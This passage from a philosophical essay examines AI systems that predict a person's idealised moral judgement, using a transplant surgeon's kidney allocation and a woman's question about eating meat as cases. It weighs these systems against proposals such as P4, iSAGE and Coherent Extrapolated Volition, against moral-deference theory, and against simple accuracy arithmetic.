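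Suppose that A would gain 8 fewer years of life than B from the transplant but has 2 more dependants, and that the surgeon likes A and has no feelings about B. The years contribute −0.64, the dependants 0.6 and the surgeon's liking for A 0.5. The total of 0.46 gives a 61 per cent chance that she chooses A. If the designer treats her liking for A as a bias and removes it, the score falls to −0.04 and the chance to 49 per cent, so the system's answer changes from A to B.

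Hardly anyone would defend giving a man a kidney because his surgeon likes him. The other two terms are more debatable. One person might object that counting dependants is unfair to people without children, and another might object that counting years of life is unfair to older patients. Each objection leads to a different corrected model.

| Terms removed as bias | Score | Chance of choosing A | Verdict |
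|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 61% | A |
| Liking | −0.04 | 49% | B |
| Liking and dependants | −0.64 | 35% | B |
| Liking and years of life | 0.60 | 65% | A |

The surgeon's past choices are the same in every row. They show that dependants influence her, but not whether they should. In this example, deciding which terms count as bias determines the verdict.

Artificial Improved Democracy partly answers this by asking people what should count. If the surgeon says her feelings about patients should not matter, the designer has her authority to remove that term. But in the surveys, people disagreed about whether dependants should count. If the surgeon wants them to count and most of the public does not, the designer has to decide whose opinion determines what is a bias, and an accurate model of either will not help with that decision.

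The prediction also depends on how the designer removes a term. In the table, the system first learns how much the surgeon's liking for a patient affects her choices and then sets that effect to zero. A designer might instead hide from the system which patients she likes. Suppose she tends to like patients with children, perhaps because they bring the children to appointments. The system would then wrongly attribute some of the effect of her liking to the children. If this raised the weight on dependants from 0.3 to 0.4, A's score would be 0.16 and his chance 54 per cent. The system would name A again, partly because of the bias the designer was trying to exclude.

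The formula treats the surgeon's choices as partly random, so the 49 per cent figure estimates how often she would choose A if she faced this case many times without the influence of liking. It is not the probability that her idealised self would judge A to be the right choice. A perfectly clear-headed surgeon with exactly these weights might pick B every time, because B is very slightly ahead, or she might consider the patients equal and flip a coin. A small error in the weights could also reverse the result, since a weight of 0.33 on dependants instead of 0.3 would put A ahead.

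A formula like this may not describe how people think. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about choosing which patient should get a kidney. Ten of them used thresholds or other rules that do not give every unit of a feature the same weight. For example, a surgeon might care a great deal whether a patient would gain at least five years, but very little whether the patient would gain twenty or twenty-eight. The formula would overstate how much A's missing eight years matter to such a surgeon.

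### Starting from principles or from a person's writing

Other proposals start from different evidence about the person. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017), the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu describe software that starts from principles its user supplies. Someone who cares about animals could ask it to find a restaurant, and it would look for one that serves only vegetarian food or meat from non-intensive farms. Many people could not state their principles precisely, so the software could ask them about various situations and work out rules from their answers. Its advice takes the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". The software resembles Firth's ideal observer but works from the user's own values. A panel of experts would set limits on those values so that it never advised anyone to kill or steal.

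This advisor corrects ignorance and inconsistency, but it does not predict whether a better-informed user would keep her principles. Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of a utilitarian, who wants to do the most good. The software often recommends that she give away most of her income. She might decide to give a third of it, or she might conclude that utilitarianism demands too much and abandon it. Giubilini and Savulescu welcome this reflection, but it means that the advisor's first answer can differ from the one she would reach after thinking it over, which is presumably closer to her idealised judgement. Similarly, Eleanor wants to know how much animal suffering should count against her enjoyment of meat, but the software could only work out what follows from a concern about that suffering.

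Medicine has a more developed practice of predicting what someone would choose. When a patient cannot communicate, doctors in many countries ask a relative or another surrogate to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this practice into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a normative claim that the right choice is the one the patient would have made. The normative claim serves the same function as the linking premise.

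According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler made the first formal proposal for a patient preference predictor in 2014. They wanted to survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, values and preferred treatments, then estimate an unconscious patient's wishes from those of similar people. Critics thought this relied too heavily on facts such as age and race, which may have little to do with the patient's own values. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personal version, usually called a P4, which is a language model that learns from material the patient has produced, such as social media posts. The P4 has also been criticised, for example in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. However, surrogates often guess wrongly, as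 *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out, so a model might be worth having even if it made many mistakes.

These predictors have an easier task than the surgeon's AI. They are meant to predict what a patient would have decided with her normal abilities, including any mistakes and prejudices she normally had. Researchers can test them fairly directly by asking healthy people which treatments they would want and checking whether the model predicts their answers.

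*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to moral advice. It describes a hypothetical system called iSAGE, a language model fine-tuned on a person's reflections on ethical topics, her social media posts, her answers to questionnaires, transcripts of her conversations about dilemmas and possibly records of her behaviour. When she asked for advice, it would describe what someone with her record tends to value and would probably do now, and give its reasons and degree of confidence.

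This approach suits Eleanor better than Artificial Improved Democracy does. She has not judged hundreds of cases about meat, but she may have written about her pets, her cooking and a documentary that upset her, and a language model can use all of it. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper acknowledges that nobody had tested such a system for moral guidance. It cites evidence from related tasks. In one 2024 study, for instance, language models were given descriptions of users and judged their preferences with over 80 per cent accuracy when the models were confident. That result is encouraging, but predicting a preference differs from predicting a considered moral judgement.

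A more basic problem is that a model of Eleanor's writing will also learn her ignorance and her prejudices. Fine-tuning does not remove them, so someone would have to add a correction, and the iSAGE proposal does not include the kind that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe. It focuses on how a person's values change over time. In one example, Alex cares deeply about her family but has a demanding new job, and iSAGE detects that career and success have gradually become more important to her. With enough data, it might even forecast how her values will develop.

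But Alex's future self is not her idealised self. She may come to care less about her family because she is always tired and rarely sees them, and she couldn't learn what she ought to do from a correct forecast of that change. The forecast might also bring the change about, if she concluded from it that she was simply a person who put work first. Giubilini and colleagues mention this danger of self-fulfilling prophecies.

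### Extrapolating everyone at once

The best-known collective proposal, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is older than all of these. It considers what a superintelligent AI should aim at. Yudkowsky explained "volition" with the example of someone who wants a diamond that is in box B but believes it is in box A. She will choose box A, but in an important sense she wants box B. Yudkowsky's AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and it would act on these wishes where they agreed.

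Yudkowsky named three difficulties with extrapolating what a person would come to want. "Spread" is unpredictability in the result, "muddle" is inconsistency in it, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. Galaxy Joe, with his tiny mirrored machines, is an extreme case of distance.

If humanity's extrapolated wishes remained divided over Eleanor's question about eating meat, Yudkowsky's AI would have no agreed wish to act on, but a personal predictor could still give each person the conclusion she would reach. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also consider combining models of individuals into a model of a group, but they note that there are several ways to do this and that it is unclear which is best.

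Coherent extrapolated volition is a goal without a procedure for reaching it. Yudkowsky expected the AI to do the extrapolating, and he wanted people's extrapolated wishes to govern how it did so. This is circular in the same way as choosing an idealisation by asking the idealised person, because someone has to start the process before there are any extrapolated wishes to consult.

### How stable and predictable people's answers are

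Every personal predictor assumes that something about the person is stable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by repeating questions. In two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, people chose between two kidney patients at a time in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. On controversial pairs, people departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. In the second study, they did so 12 to 14 per cent of the time on controversial pairs, compared with about 1 per cent on uncontroversial ones.

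Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with a larger group. They analysed the answers of 404 people who had completed at least three sessions, each with 60 pairs of patients who differed in up to eight features. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent on pairs they found harder, and people who considered more features were also less consistent.

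These figures limit what any predictor can achieve. If a surgeon faced with a difficult pair chooses patient A 86 per cent of the time and B the rest, at random, a predictor with a perfect model of her choices will always name A and be right 86 per cent of the time. Her own answers on two different days would match only about 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A system could exceed 86 per cent only if it could also predict when she would lapse and choose B, for instance from the hour at which she was woken.

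Keswani and colleagues then measured how instability affects prediction. They trained neural networks on 80 per cent of each person's choices and tested them on the rest. They compared these personal models with the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on half of all participants' pooled choices. The personal models made fewer errors than GPT-2 for every type of participant, but they did much worse on the 153 people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted. One type of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 people who were stable in both respects. Its errors on the unstable group also tended to increase with the number of questions since training.

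The comparison counts in favour of modelling individuals, but it is weak evidence about language models in general. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, is far less capable than the models of 2026, and training it on pooled choices gave it little chance to learn how individuals differed. A recent model that had read years of someone's writing might do considerably better on kidney choices, though any randomness in that person's answers would still limit its accuracy. The participants were also members of the public choosing between hypothetical patients over a few days, so a transplant surgeon might be more consistent.

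An idealised prediction also depends on why people's judgements change. Over the sessions, many of the more consistent participants came to rely more heavily on the features they already considered most important. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been tiring and looking for shortcuts, or working out what they really thought. A predictor should give more weight to their early answers if they were tiring, and to their late ones if they were forming a considered view. The record of choices is the same in both cases, so the researchers conclude that predictors also need information about people's reasoning.

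### Testing a prediction about a judgement nobody has made

All these measurements compare a model's predictions with answers that people actually gave. A high score does not show that the model can predict idealised judgements, and a higher-scoring model may even predict them worse. In the kidney example, the formula that includes the surgeon's liking for patients will predict her actual choices better than the corrected formula, because her liking influences those choices. A designer who picked the model that scored best on past choices would therefore pick the one that reproduced her favouritism. Two systems could also agree about every choice she has ever made and disagree about her idealised judgement, as the rows of the table do.

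Researchers can, however, improve a real person's situation in some respects and see whether she responds as the system predicted. They could show the surgeon a difficult pair of patients at 3 a.m. and have the system predict what she would say under better conditions. The next day, after she had slept, they would give her the full charts without the patients' names and ask again. For Eleanor, they could recruit meat-eaters who resemble her, record a prediction for each, and then let them read about farming, visit farms and discuss the question for several weeks. They should keep the predictions from the participants, because an earlier experiment found that feedback can change people's kidney judgements.

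Such a test needs a sensible baseline. In the kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues found that 4 of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the discussion. A system that predicted no change for anyone would have been right about the other 16 without modelling the effects of deliberation at all. A good predictor must therefore identify which people will change their minds and in which direction, which overall accuracy alone doesn't show.

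Even if the test succeeded, the result might depend on the order in which Eleanor's counterparts read the material, or on who led the discussion. Some people would also remain unsettled at the end. Six of the 20 interviewees lacked confidence in their judgements, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their decision. And correctly predicting the effect of a month's reading would not show that the system could predict the effect of knowing everything.

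How much this matters depends on how demanding the standard of idealisation is. If the surgeon's idealised self is the surgeon after a night's sleep, with the charts but without knowing which patient is which, researchers can create those conditions and ask her. They can only approximate an Eleanor who has understood both a farm childhood and a vegetarian one. No experiment could produce an omniscient Eleanor, so a prediction about her would rest entirely on the assumption that the patterns found in smaller improvements continue.

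## What kind of deference this is

If the prediction is accurate and Eleanor gives up meat because of it, she has relied on the AI. But people rely on machines for facts all the time, and we don't usually think worse of them for it. Perhaps she has deferred only about her own psychology and has done the moral part herself.

### The two-step argument

On this view, Eleanor reasons as follows:

1. My idealised self would judge that I ought not to eat meat.
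2. If my idealised self would judge that I ought not to do something, then I ought not to do it.
3. Therefore, I ought not to eat meat.

The AI supplies only the first line, a psychological prediction. Eleanor supplies the second, the linking premise, and draws the conclusion herself. Her case would then be what Howell calls empirical moral deference, in which a person adopts a moral view because someone else knows more about the non-moral facts. For instance, one might accept that eating meat is wrong on the word of someone who has worked out how vegetarianism affects markets. Howell generally finds this kind of deference unproblematic.

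Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony: Once More with Feeling*, describes similar reasoning. He distinguishes relying on moral testimony directly, by forming a moral judgement solely on someone's word, from relying on it indirectly, as one basis among others. For example, a woman might believe that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain when people catch or kill them. A friend who shares this belief, and who is an expert on which animals feel pain, tells her that eating fish is wrong. She can take the remark as evidence that fish feel pain and reach the moral conclusion herself. Fletcher sees nothing wrong with this. He adds that many religious believers accept a general premise connecting right and wrong with God's commands, which leaves less room for direct deference to religious authorities. Eleanor's reasoning has the same form as theirs, with her idealised self in God's place.

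Whether the argument works for Eleanor depends partly on why she accepts the linking premise. She may have good grounds of her own, for example if she has often changed her mind after learning more and can see that her later judgements were better. But if she accepts it because the company that sells the app assures her it is true, she has still deferred on a moral question, only at an earlier stage.

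The surgeon's grounds for deferring must also support the system's particular standard of idealisation. She may rightly believe that she would judge better without bias, but the system might count her concern for patients' dependants as a bias. Unless she knows this and agrees, she is deferring to the designer on the moral question of whether dependants should matter.

The inference also doesn't show Eleanor why eating meat is wrong. In the fish example, the woman infers that fish feel pain, and their pain is the reason not to eat them. On the evidential reading, the judgement of Eleanor's idealised self is only evidence that some such reason exists. On the constitutive reading, that judgement does make the moral claim true, but Eleanor still doesn't know what her idealised self objects to. She couldn't tell whether the verdict also covers oysters, or an animal that died of old age.

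A more serious problem is that the argument applies to almost every case of deference. When Eleanor's friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, Eleanor could reason that her friend believes this, that her friend's moral beliefs are usually true, and that eating meat is therefore probably wrong. Here too, the first premise is psychological and Eleanor supplies the second. If that were enough to make the conclusion her own, hardly anyone would defer on a moral question.

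Howell imagines learning from a brain scan what someone really thinks about a moral question, and adopting that opinion. He considers this problematic even though the other person cannot lie. The scan provides only psychological information, but whoever relies on it holds the moral belief because somebody else does.

Ordinary conversation provides some further evidence. Fletcher points out that "It's on 21st street. Ruth told me" is a normal answer when someone asks where the stadium is. "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke or a roundabout report of Ruth's opinion. Eleanor could naturally say that she would object to meat if she thought about it more, and that an AI had told her so. It would sound much odder to say that eating meat is wrong and give the same source. The oddity appears when she moves from a claim about her own psychology to a moral claim, which is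 the step she was supposed to have taken herself. This evidence is not conclusive because, as Fletcher acknowledges, listeners may simply expect anyone who calls an act wrong to explain why.

Eleanor therefore defers on a moral matter, although the AI makes no moral claim. If she has thought carefully about the linking premise, she has done some moral thinking about whose judgement to follow. But she has left the question about meat to her idealised self.

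### From existing values to new ones

Howell ranks kinds of moral deference by how troubling he finds them, starting with empirical deference as the least troubling. Derivative deference is next. In this kind, the adviser works out what a person's existing values imply. Howell gives the example of a man whose parents ask him whether they were good parents. The man believes that he shouldn't lie and also that he must honour his father and mother, so he asks a priest which belief should take priority. The priest acts as "a sort of moral calculator".

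Derivative deference is more troubling when the person doesn't know which of his values the priest used or how the priest weighed them. He may not even know that the priest used his values. The most troubling kind is foundational deference, in which the person adopts a new value that doesn't derive from any he already has. Howell's extreme case is Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he has to ask Google whether causing unnecessary pain is bad.

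The surgeon's deference on the night of the transplant is partly empirical. She has not read the charts, so if the system names patient B, she can reasonably infer that the charts contain something in B's favour. Fletcher interprets an example from Philip Nickel similarly. A man wonders whether to lend rent money to a friend who is addicted to heroin and alcohol, and his mother advises him to wait until the friend gets his life together. Mother and son presumably care about the same things, so he can take her advice as evidence that a loan would prolong the addiction.

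The rest of the surgeon's deference is derivative. If the system shows her that B would gain eight more years of life, that A has two more dependants, and how much weight she normally gives to each, it works like Howell's priest. If it shows only B's name, she knows that the prediction is based on her values but not which of them determined the result.

The surgeon's deference need not be more troubling when the system corrects her bias. In *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Davia and Palmira (2015) describe a teacher whose student has disrupted his class all semester. He worries that his frustration will make him mark the student's paper too harshly, so he asks a colleague what grade it deserves and gives that grade. Davia and Palmira see nothing suspicious in this. A surgeon who distrusts her liking for patient A is in a similar position. It would be different if she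 thought dependants should count, but the system ignored them because most of the public thinks they should not. She would then be following other people's values, and her deference would be at least partly foundational.

Eleanor's place on the scale is harder to determine, because her idealised self could have reached the same verdict in several ways.

| What the idealisation changes | How idealised Eleanor reaches her verdict | Kind of deference |
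|---|---|---|
| A factual mistake | She already objects to painful slaughter and learns how common it is | Empirical |
| Her weighing of reasons | She already cares about animals and about family traditions, and works out which matters more | Derivative |
| An inconsistency | She objects to cruelty to dogs but not to pigs, and gives up one of these views | Between derivative and foundational |
| Her experience | Months in slaughterhouses give her a concern for animals that she never had | Foundational |

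The inconsistency falls between the two kinds because Eleanor's present values may not determine which view she should give up. If they don't, the idealisation procedure partly determines the choice. The AI in her example gives no reasons, so she cannot tell which row describes her. Even if the second row does, her deference would be derivative deference with ignorance.

Stronger idealisation tends to move a case down the table. A system that only corrects Eleanor's mistakes about farming will probably leave her values unchanged, but one that gives her many new experiences may well change them. Galaxy Joe is far beyond the last row. A designer who improves Eleanor in more ways to give the verdict more authority therefore risks turning derivative deference into foundational deference.

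A defender of strong idealisation could reply that even Eleanor's new concern for animals derives from her present values, because it is what they would grow into. But this is a weaker sense of "derives" than the one in the priest example. The priest applies values the person already holds, and could explain his reasoning to that person. Values can also grow into others through experiences the person would not accept as reasons, as when the altruist in Carlsmith's example reads a novel and becomes an egoist. The reply is more convincing if Eleanor now wants such experiences to change her. For example, she may have avoided slaughterhouse films because she suspects that they would change her mind and that she ought to let them.

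### Deferring to another version of oneself

Howell thinks deference can still be a problem when the source is oneself. In his example, a man with moral amnesia readopts his old belief about abortion. Doubts about the man's former competence do not explain the problem, since they would also apply to his present competence.

Howell's explanation is that the belief may have fitted the man's former feelings and convictions but not his present ones. Similarly, he says, if a woman who thinks abortion permissible learns that she will one day think it wrong, she can expect her present view to fit her less well over time, but the new view may not fit her yet. He considers it inappropriate to force a value on a person at one time just because she might hold it at another.

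This seems to apply at least as strongly to an idealised self. The amnesiac may recover his memories, and the woman will presumably grow into her new belief, but Eleanor will never become her idealised self.

An idealised self does have one advantage over past and future selves. The amnesiac's old belief may have come from ignorance or family pressure, and the woman's future belief may come from fatigue. A designer specifies an idealised self to exclude such influences, which gives Eleanor better reason to think the verdict is true. But on Howell's view, better evidence can outweigh the drawback of deferring without removing it.

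Whether the idealised self will ever exist probably matters less than how much she differs from the actual one. The surgeon's idealised self may be little more than the surgeon the next afternoon, when she has slept and can read the charts. Someone who holds back an angry email at midnight because she expects to disapprove of it in the morning also defers to a later self, and most people would call her sensible. The amnesiac, by contrast, has lost touch with the values that supported his old belief.

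### McGrath's puzzle for moral realism

Discomfort with moral deference may also be evidence about the nature of morality. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath presents this discomfort as a puzzle for moral realists, who believe in moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If such facts are neither trivial nor unknowable, some people should be better than others at discovering them. Deferring to those people should then be no stranger than deferring to experts on geography.

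Davia and Palmira illustrate the contrast with two examples. Luc believes that Tartu is in Estonia solely because Sarah, whom he regards as a geography expert, told him so. John believes that eating meat is permissible solely because Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, told him so. Luc's deference seems normal, but John's seems suspicious. McGrath thinks such cases cast some doubt on realism, though she does not claim that they refute it, and she favours a reply that appeals to the importance of understanding moral reasons.

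The suspicion would be easy to explain if "eating meat is wrong" meant only that the speaker disapproves of it. John would then be asking Stephanie whether he disapproves of eating meat. As McGrath observes, people have privileged access to their own mental states, so it is usually odd to defer to others about them.

A view on which moral truth depends on a person's own *idealised* attitudes has different implications. If Stephanie answered from her own values, it would still be a mistake for John to ask her, since what is wrong relative to her might not be wrong relative to him. But John has no privileged access to what he would think after years of reflection. A close friend who has watched him change his mind many times might be a better judge of that, and an accurate predictor might be better still. On this view, what is wrong for John is not obvious, and others can be experts on it.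 Deferring to a reliable predictor should therefore seem as normal as deferring to Sarah about Tartu.

The puzzle therefore arises again on the constitutive reading. Davia and Palmira argue that it affects many views besides realism, including Christine Korsgaard's theory, in which the same moral requirements follow for everyone from what it takes to be an agent. They exempt theories that make moral truth relative to each person's practical commitments, because there is then no objective fact to defer about. But these theories seem to face the puzzle too if someone else can be better than John at working out what his commitments imply.

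One could test this by comparing people's reactions to two equally reliable apps, one that reports moral truths and one that reports users' own idealised attitudes. If both apps caused the same discomfort, that would count against the constitutive reading as much as against realism. If the second app caused much less discomfort, that would give the constitutive reading some support.

A defender of the constitutive reading could still explain some discomfort with the second app. Howell thinks it is odd to defer about whether someone is sexually attractive, because the person who defers is isolated from the reactions that make the judgement true. Eleanor is similarly isolated from her idealised reactions, however accurately the AI predicts them.

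Davia and Palmira's own explanation has a surprising consequence for predictors. McGrath limits her puzzle to pure deference, which they interpret as requiring that both people know the same non-moral facts and that neither is more biased, tired or drunk than the other. Davia and Palmira argue that two such people are epistemic peers, meaning they are equally well placed to answer the question. It is irrational to abandon one's own view entirely for a peer's. Even philosophers who think people should respond to a peer's disagreement recommend only moving towards the peer's view or suspending judgement.

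But Eleanor's idealised self is by definition better informed, clearer-headed or less biased than she is, so the two are not peers. Eleanor's deference is pure in the sense that she already has the relevant facts, but it can't be pure by this stricter test. If Davia and Palmira are right about what makes moral deference suspicious, her deference doesn't have that problem.

This is a good argument that deferring to one's idealised self is less troubling than deferring to someone no better placed than oneself. But it does not explain the reaction to Google Morals. Howell assumes that the app is more reliable than many of its users, and he still finds something wrong with relying on it.

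Fletcher looks for an explanation that realists can accept and that also covers other kinds of judgement. He finds it strange to believe that a painting is beautiful solely because someone said so, or to accept solely on a doctor's word that one would be better off giving up athletic achievement for somewhat better health. He sees nothing strange in asking the doctor how to become healthier. His explanation starts from the difficulty of forming feelings on someone else's word. For example, a person who is told only that it would be appropriate to resent a stranger cannot simply begin to resent him.

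Eleanor may similarly accept the AI's verdict but feel nothing when she looks at a steak. This could happen whether moral facts are independent of her or depend on her idealised attitudes. If Fletcher is right, discomfort with moral deference is weak evidence for either view.

### Testimony or an instrument reading?

Eleanor's original friend gave her testimony, but it is less clear that an AI can. As Bell explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something. An intention is a mental state, and Bell assumes that current AI systems have no mental states, though he notes that some philosophers disagree. If he is right, the predictor's output is more like a thermometer reading than a friend's advice.

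Some philosophers have responded by changing the concepts. Ori Freiman introduced the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that resemble testimony, and Rico Hauswald revised the definition of an epistemic authority so that AI systems can qualify. Bell doubts that such revisions help much to answer the questions people care about, such as when it is reasonable to rely on an AI. He proposes modelling an AI as a human testifier, without claiming that it is one. This works when the two are similar in the ways that matter for the question.

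The classification makes little difference to whether Eleanor defers. Howell notes that deference does not require testimony. In his brain-scan case, someone who relies on the scan defers to the person in the scanner, and the machine only reveals what that person thinks. Eleanor likewise uses the predictor to defer to her idealised self.

The person in the scanner actually believes something, whereas Eleanor's idealised self does not exist. But Howell already counts it as deference when someone relies on a belief she has not yet formed. Including a belief she would form under better conditions seems a small further step. If we excluded it, Eleanor would avoid deference on a technicality, even though she still could not see why eating meat is wrong.

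The classification matters more for what Eleanor can expect of her source. She can blame a friend who carelessly tells her that eating meat is wrong. Bell notes that many philosophers think trust, unlike reliance, is a relationship between persons. If the predictor only provides readings, Eleanor can rely on it but perhaps cannot trust it in this sense, and feeling betrayed by it would make no sense.

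She can still have a complaint against the people who built the AI. Like a thermometer, it cannot lie, but its makers can rig it. A company with investments in meat, for example, could adjust what its system treats as clear thinking.

It may also affect how much checking she needs to do. Howell points out that people often accept directions from strangers whose reliability they have not established. Some philosophers think that testimony in general deserves this default acceptance, but it is hard to see why an unfamiliar instrument would. A visitor may reasonably believe a passer-by about the way to the station, but he would be foolish to follow a compass he had just found in the street without checking it.

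The wording of the output can hide this. A system like the surgeon's could display "B, 51 per cent", which nobody would mistake for a friend's advice. A language model could turn a similar estimate about Eleanor into a warm message telling her that she shouldn't eat meat. Such a message leaves out the idealised self, so nothing prompts Eleanor to ask whether she accepts the linking premise. The designer has in effect accepted it for her, and she never makes the inference that was supposed to make the moral conclusion her own.

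## How far the report is evidence of what you ought to do

Eleanor needs to know how likely the predictor's output is to be right, whether it is more like a friend's advice or an instrument reading. On the evidential reading of the linking premise, this depends on how accurately the predictor predicts her idealised judgement and how reliable that judgement is.

### Two chances of error

Take a question with only two answers, such as whether it is wrong for Eleanor to eat meat. Let p be the chance that the prediction matches her idealised judgement, and let r be the chance that her idealised judgement is correct. If the two kinds of error are independent, the prediction matches a correct judgement with chance pr. The report is also correct when both go wrong, because on a yes-or-no question a mistaken prediction of a mistaken judgement lands on the right answer. This happens with chance (1−p)(1−r).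 So:

Chance that the report is correct = pr + (1−p)(1−r)

Suppose, using invented figures, that p is 0.85 and r is 0.9. The chance that the report is correct is then 0.765 + 0.015, or 78 per cent, which is lower than either p or r.

Suppose also that Eleanor, thinking for herself, gets questions of this kind right 70 per cent of the time. The report is a better guide than she is if 0.9p + 0.1(1−p) is greater than 0.7, which means that p must exceed 0.75. The threshold rises as r falls. If her idealised self were right only 80 per cent of the time, p would have to exceed about 0.83. If her idealised self were no more reliable than she is, even a perfect predictor would only equal her own record. (On the constitutive reading, r is 1 by definition, and the report is exactly as reliable as the prediction.)

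The formula also implies that more ambitious idealisation can make the report less reliable. A designer might raise r to 0.98 by imagining an Eleanor who knows far more, but that Eleanor would be harder to predict. If p fell to 0.65 as a result, the report would be right only 64 per cent of the time, and Eleanor would do better without it.

Two assumptions make the report look slightly more reliable than it is. The first is that only two patients are waiting for a kidney. With five, a misprediction by the system would seldom cancel out a mistake by the idealised self. The second is that the two kinds of error are independent, which they may not be. If the idealised self is right on 90 of 100 two-option questions and the system mispredicts her on 15, the report's accuracy depends on where the mispredictions fall. The report is correct 75 times if all 15 fall on questions she would get right,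 and 95 times if 10 of them fall on the questions she would get wrong. The lower figure seems the more realistic worry, because a system trained on Eleanor's present opinions will probably do worst where her idealised self has corrected them.

### When the surgeon and the AI agree

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim that if the AI agrees with the surgeon's choice, she may be more confident than if it had disagreed. This leaves open whether agreement should make her more confident than she was before she saw the AI's prediction, and by how much.

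On the same invented figures, the report is right 78 per cent of the time and the surgeon 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are right 54.6 per cent of the time (0.78 × 0.70) and both are wrong 6.6 per cent of the time (0.22 × 0.30). With only two patients to choose from, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which is 61.2 per cent of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 54.6/61.2, or about 89 per cent.

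But the system learned from the surgeon. If she has undervalued older patients for years, and nobody has listed this as a bias, the system will undervalue them too. Suppose, then, that she and the system are both right in the same 65 per cent of cases, while each is as reliable overall as before.

| In 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 546 | 650 |
| Only the report right | 234 | 130 |
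| Only the surgeon right | 154 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 66 | 170 |
| Chance that the verdict is right when they agree | 89% | 79% |
| Chance that the report is right when they disagree | 60% | 72% |

When the model tends to make the same errors as the surgeon, the two agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that she is right. It raises her confidence from 70 to 79 per cent, barely more than the report alone would justify. Disagreement is rarer and more informative. A model that copied her perfectly, including her faults, would always agree with her, so its agreement would be no evidence that she is right.

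Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's claim holds, since on either assumption the surgeon should be far more confident in her choice if the system agrees with it than if it disagrees. The stronger claim, that agreement should make her much more confident than she was before, depends on where her errors come from. Being woken at 3 a.m. affects her judgement but not the system's prediction, so agreement is decent evidence that she has not made a mistake because she is groggy. It is poor evidence that she is fair to older patients, because the system cannot detect a prejudice she brings to every case unless the designer has corrected for it.

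Agreement is even weaker evidence if the surgeon sees the prediction before she makes up her mind. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked people 14 questions and then gave them a random assessment of their moral outlook, supposedly from an AI. The participants then chose between potential kidney recipients in 20 pairs. Those who had read that they would care more about life expectancy favoured patients with longer life expectancy. A surgeon could likewise end up agreeing with the system because it had influenced her, so she should choose a patient before looking at the prediction.

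### The credentials problem

All these figures are invented, and r is the hardest to replace with a real one. To measure how often Eleanor's idealised self is right about ethics, someone would need a list of correct moral answers.

Human advisers raise a similar difficulty, which philosophers call the credentials problem. *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and Nonexpert Credibility* adopts Alvin Goldman's definition of an expert as someone with an extensive fund of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply it to new questions. On this definition expertise depends on actual reliability, so an astrophysicist with an excellent reputation might not be an expert. People normally judge reliability by track record. But it seems that Eleanor can tell whether a moral adviser has been right in the past only if she can already recognise the moral truth, in which case she does not need an expert.

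Howell thinks this problem is less peculiar to ethics than it looks. Someone might judge well about some values, use those judgements to establish an adviser's track record, and then defer to the adviser about other values. People can also take someone else's word that an adviser is reliable, as they do when they trust a scientist because of her post or the journals that publish her. At the highest levels of science, only a few specialists can assess one another's records, and nobody thinks it improper for others to defer to them.

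Howell also doubts that people must establish a source's reliability before they can learn from it. If they always had to, they would need a second source to establish that the first was reliable, a third to establish that the second was, and so on without end. McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, likewise argues that there is no difference in principle between how moral and non-moral testimony pass on justification, and that all the major theories of testimony support this conclusion.

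One could object that moral disagreement is too widespread for us to trust moral advisers by default. Howell replies that almost everyone agrees it is wrong to torture people for fun, yet deferring about that seems, if anything, worse than deferring about a controversial question. This reply works well for his purpose, which is to explain why deference makes people uneasy. It does not help Eleanor much, because she wants to know what to believe about eating meat, and people who have thought hard about that disagree. But Howell also points out that disagreement undermines moral intuition as well as testimony. The disagreement gives Eleanor a reason to be less sure of the report, but it does not show that she should prefer her own hunch.

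Howell's suggestion about track records suits the surgeon fairly well, because she can check the system against pairs of patients where she is confident of the answer. But she needs help with the hard pairs, and a good score on the easy ones may not carry over to them.

An example from David Enoch, which Fritz discusses in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, suggests a way to assess reliability on harder questions. Emotion easily sways Enoch's judgements about military action, whereas a colleague judges more carefully. They have often disagreed at first about a particular action, and over time Enoch has come to agree with the colleague. Fritz thinks that Enoch is surely justified in considering his colleague more reliable, although Enoch has no independent list of justified wars against which to check their judgements.

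The surgeon could do something similar by reconsidering her disagreements with the AI the next day. If she usually ends up agreeing with the AI's choice, she has evidence that p is high. This is evidence about r only if she assumes that her later judgement is more likely to be true.

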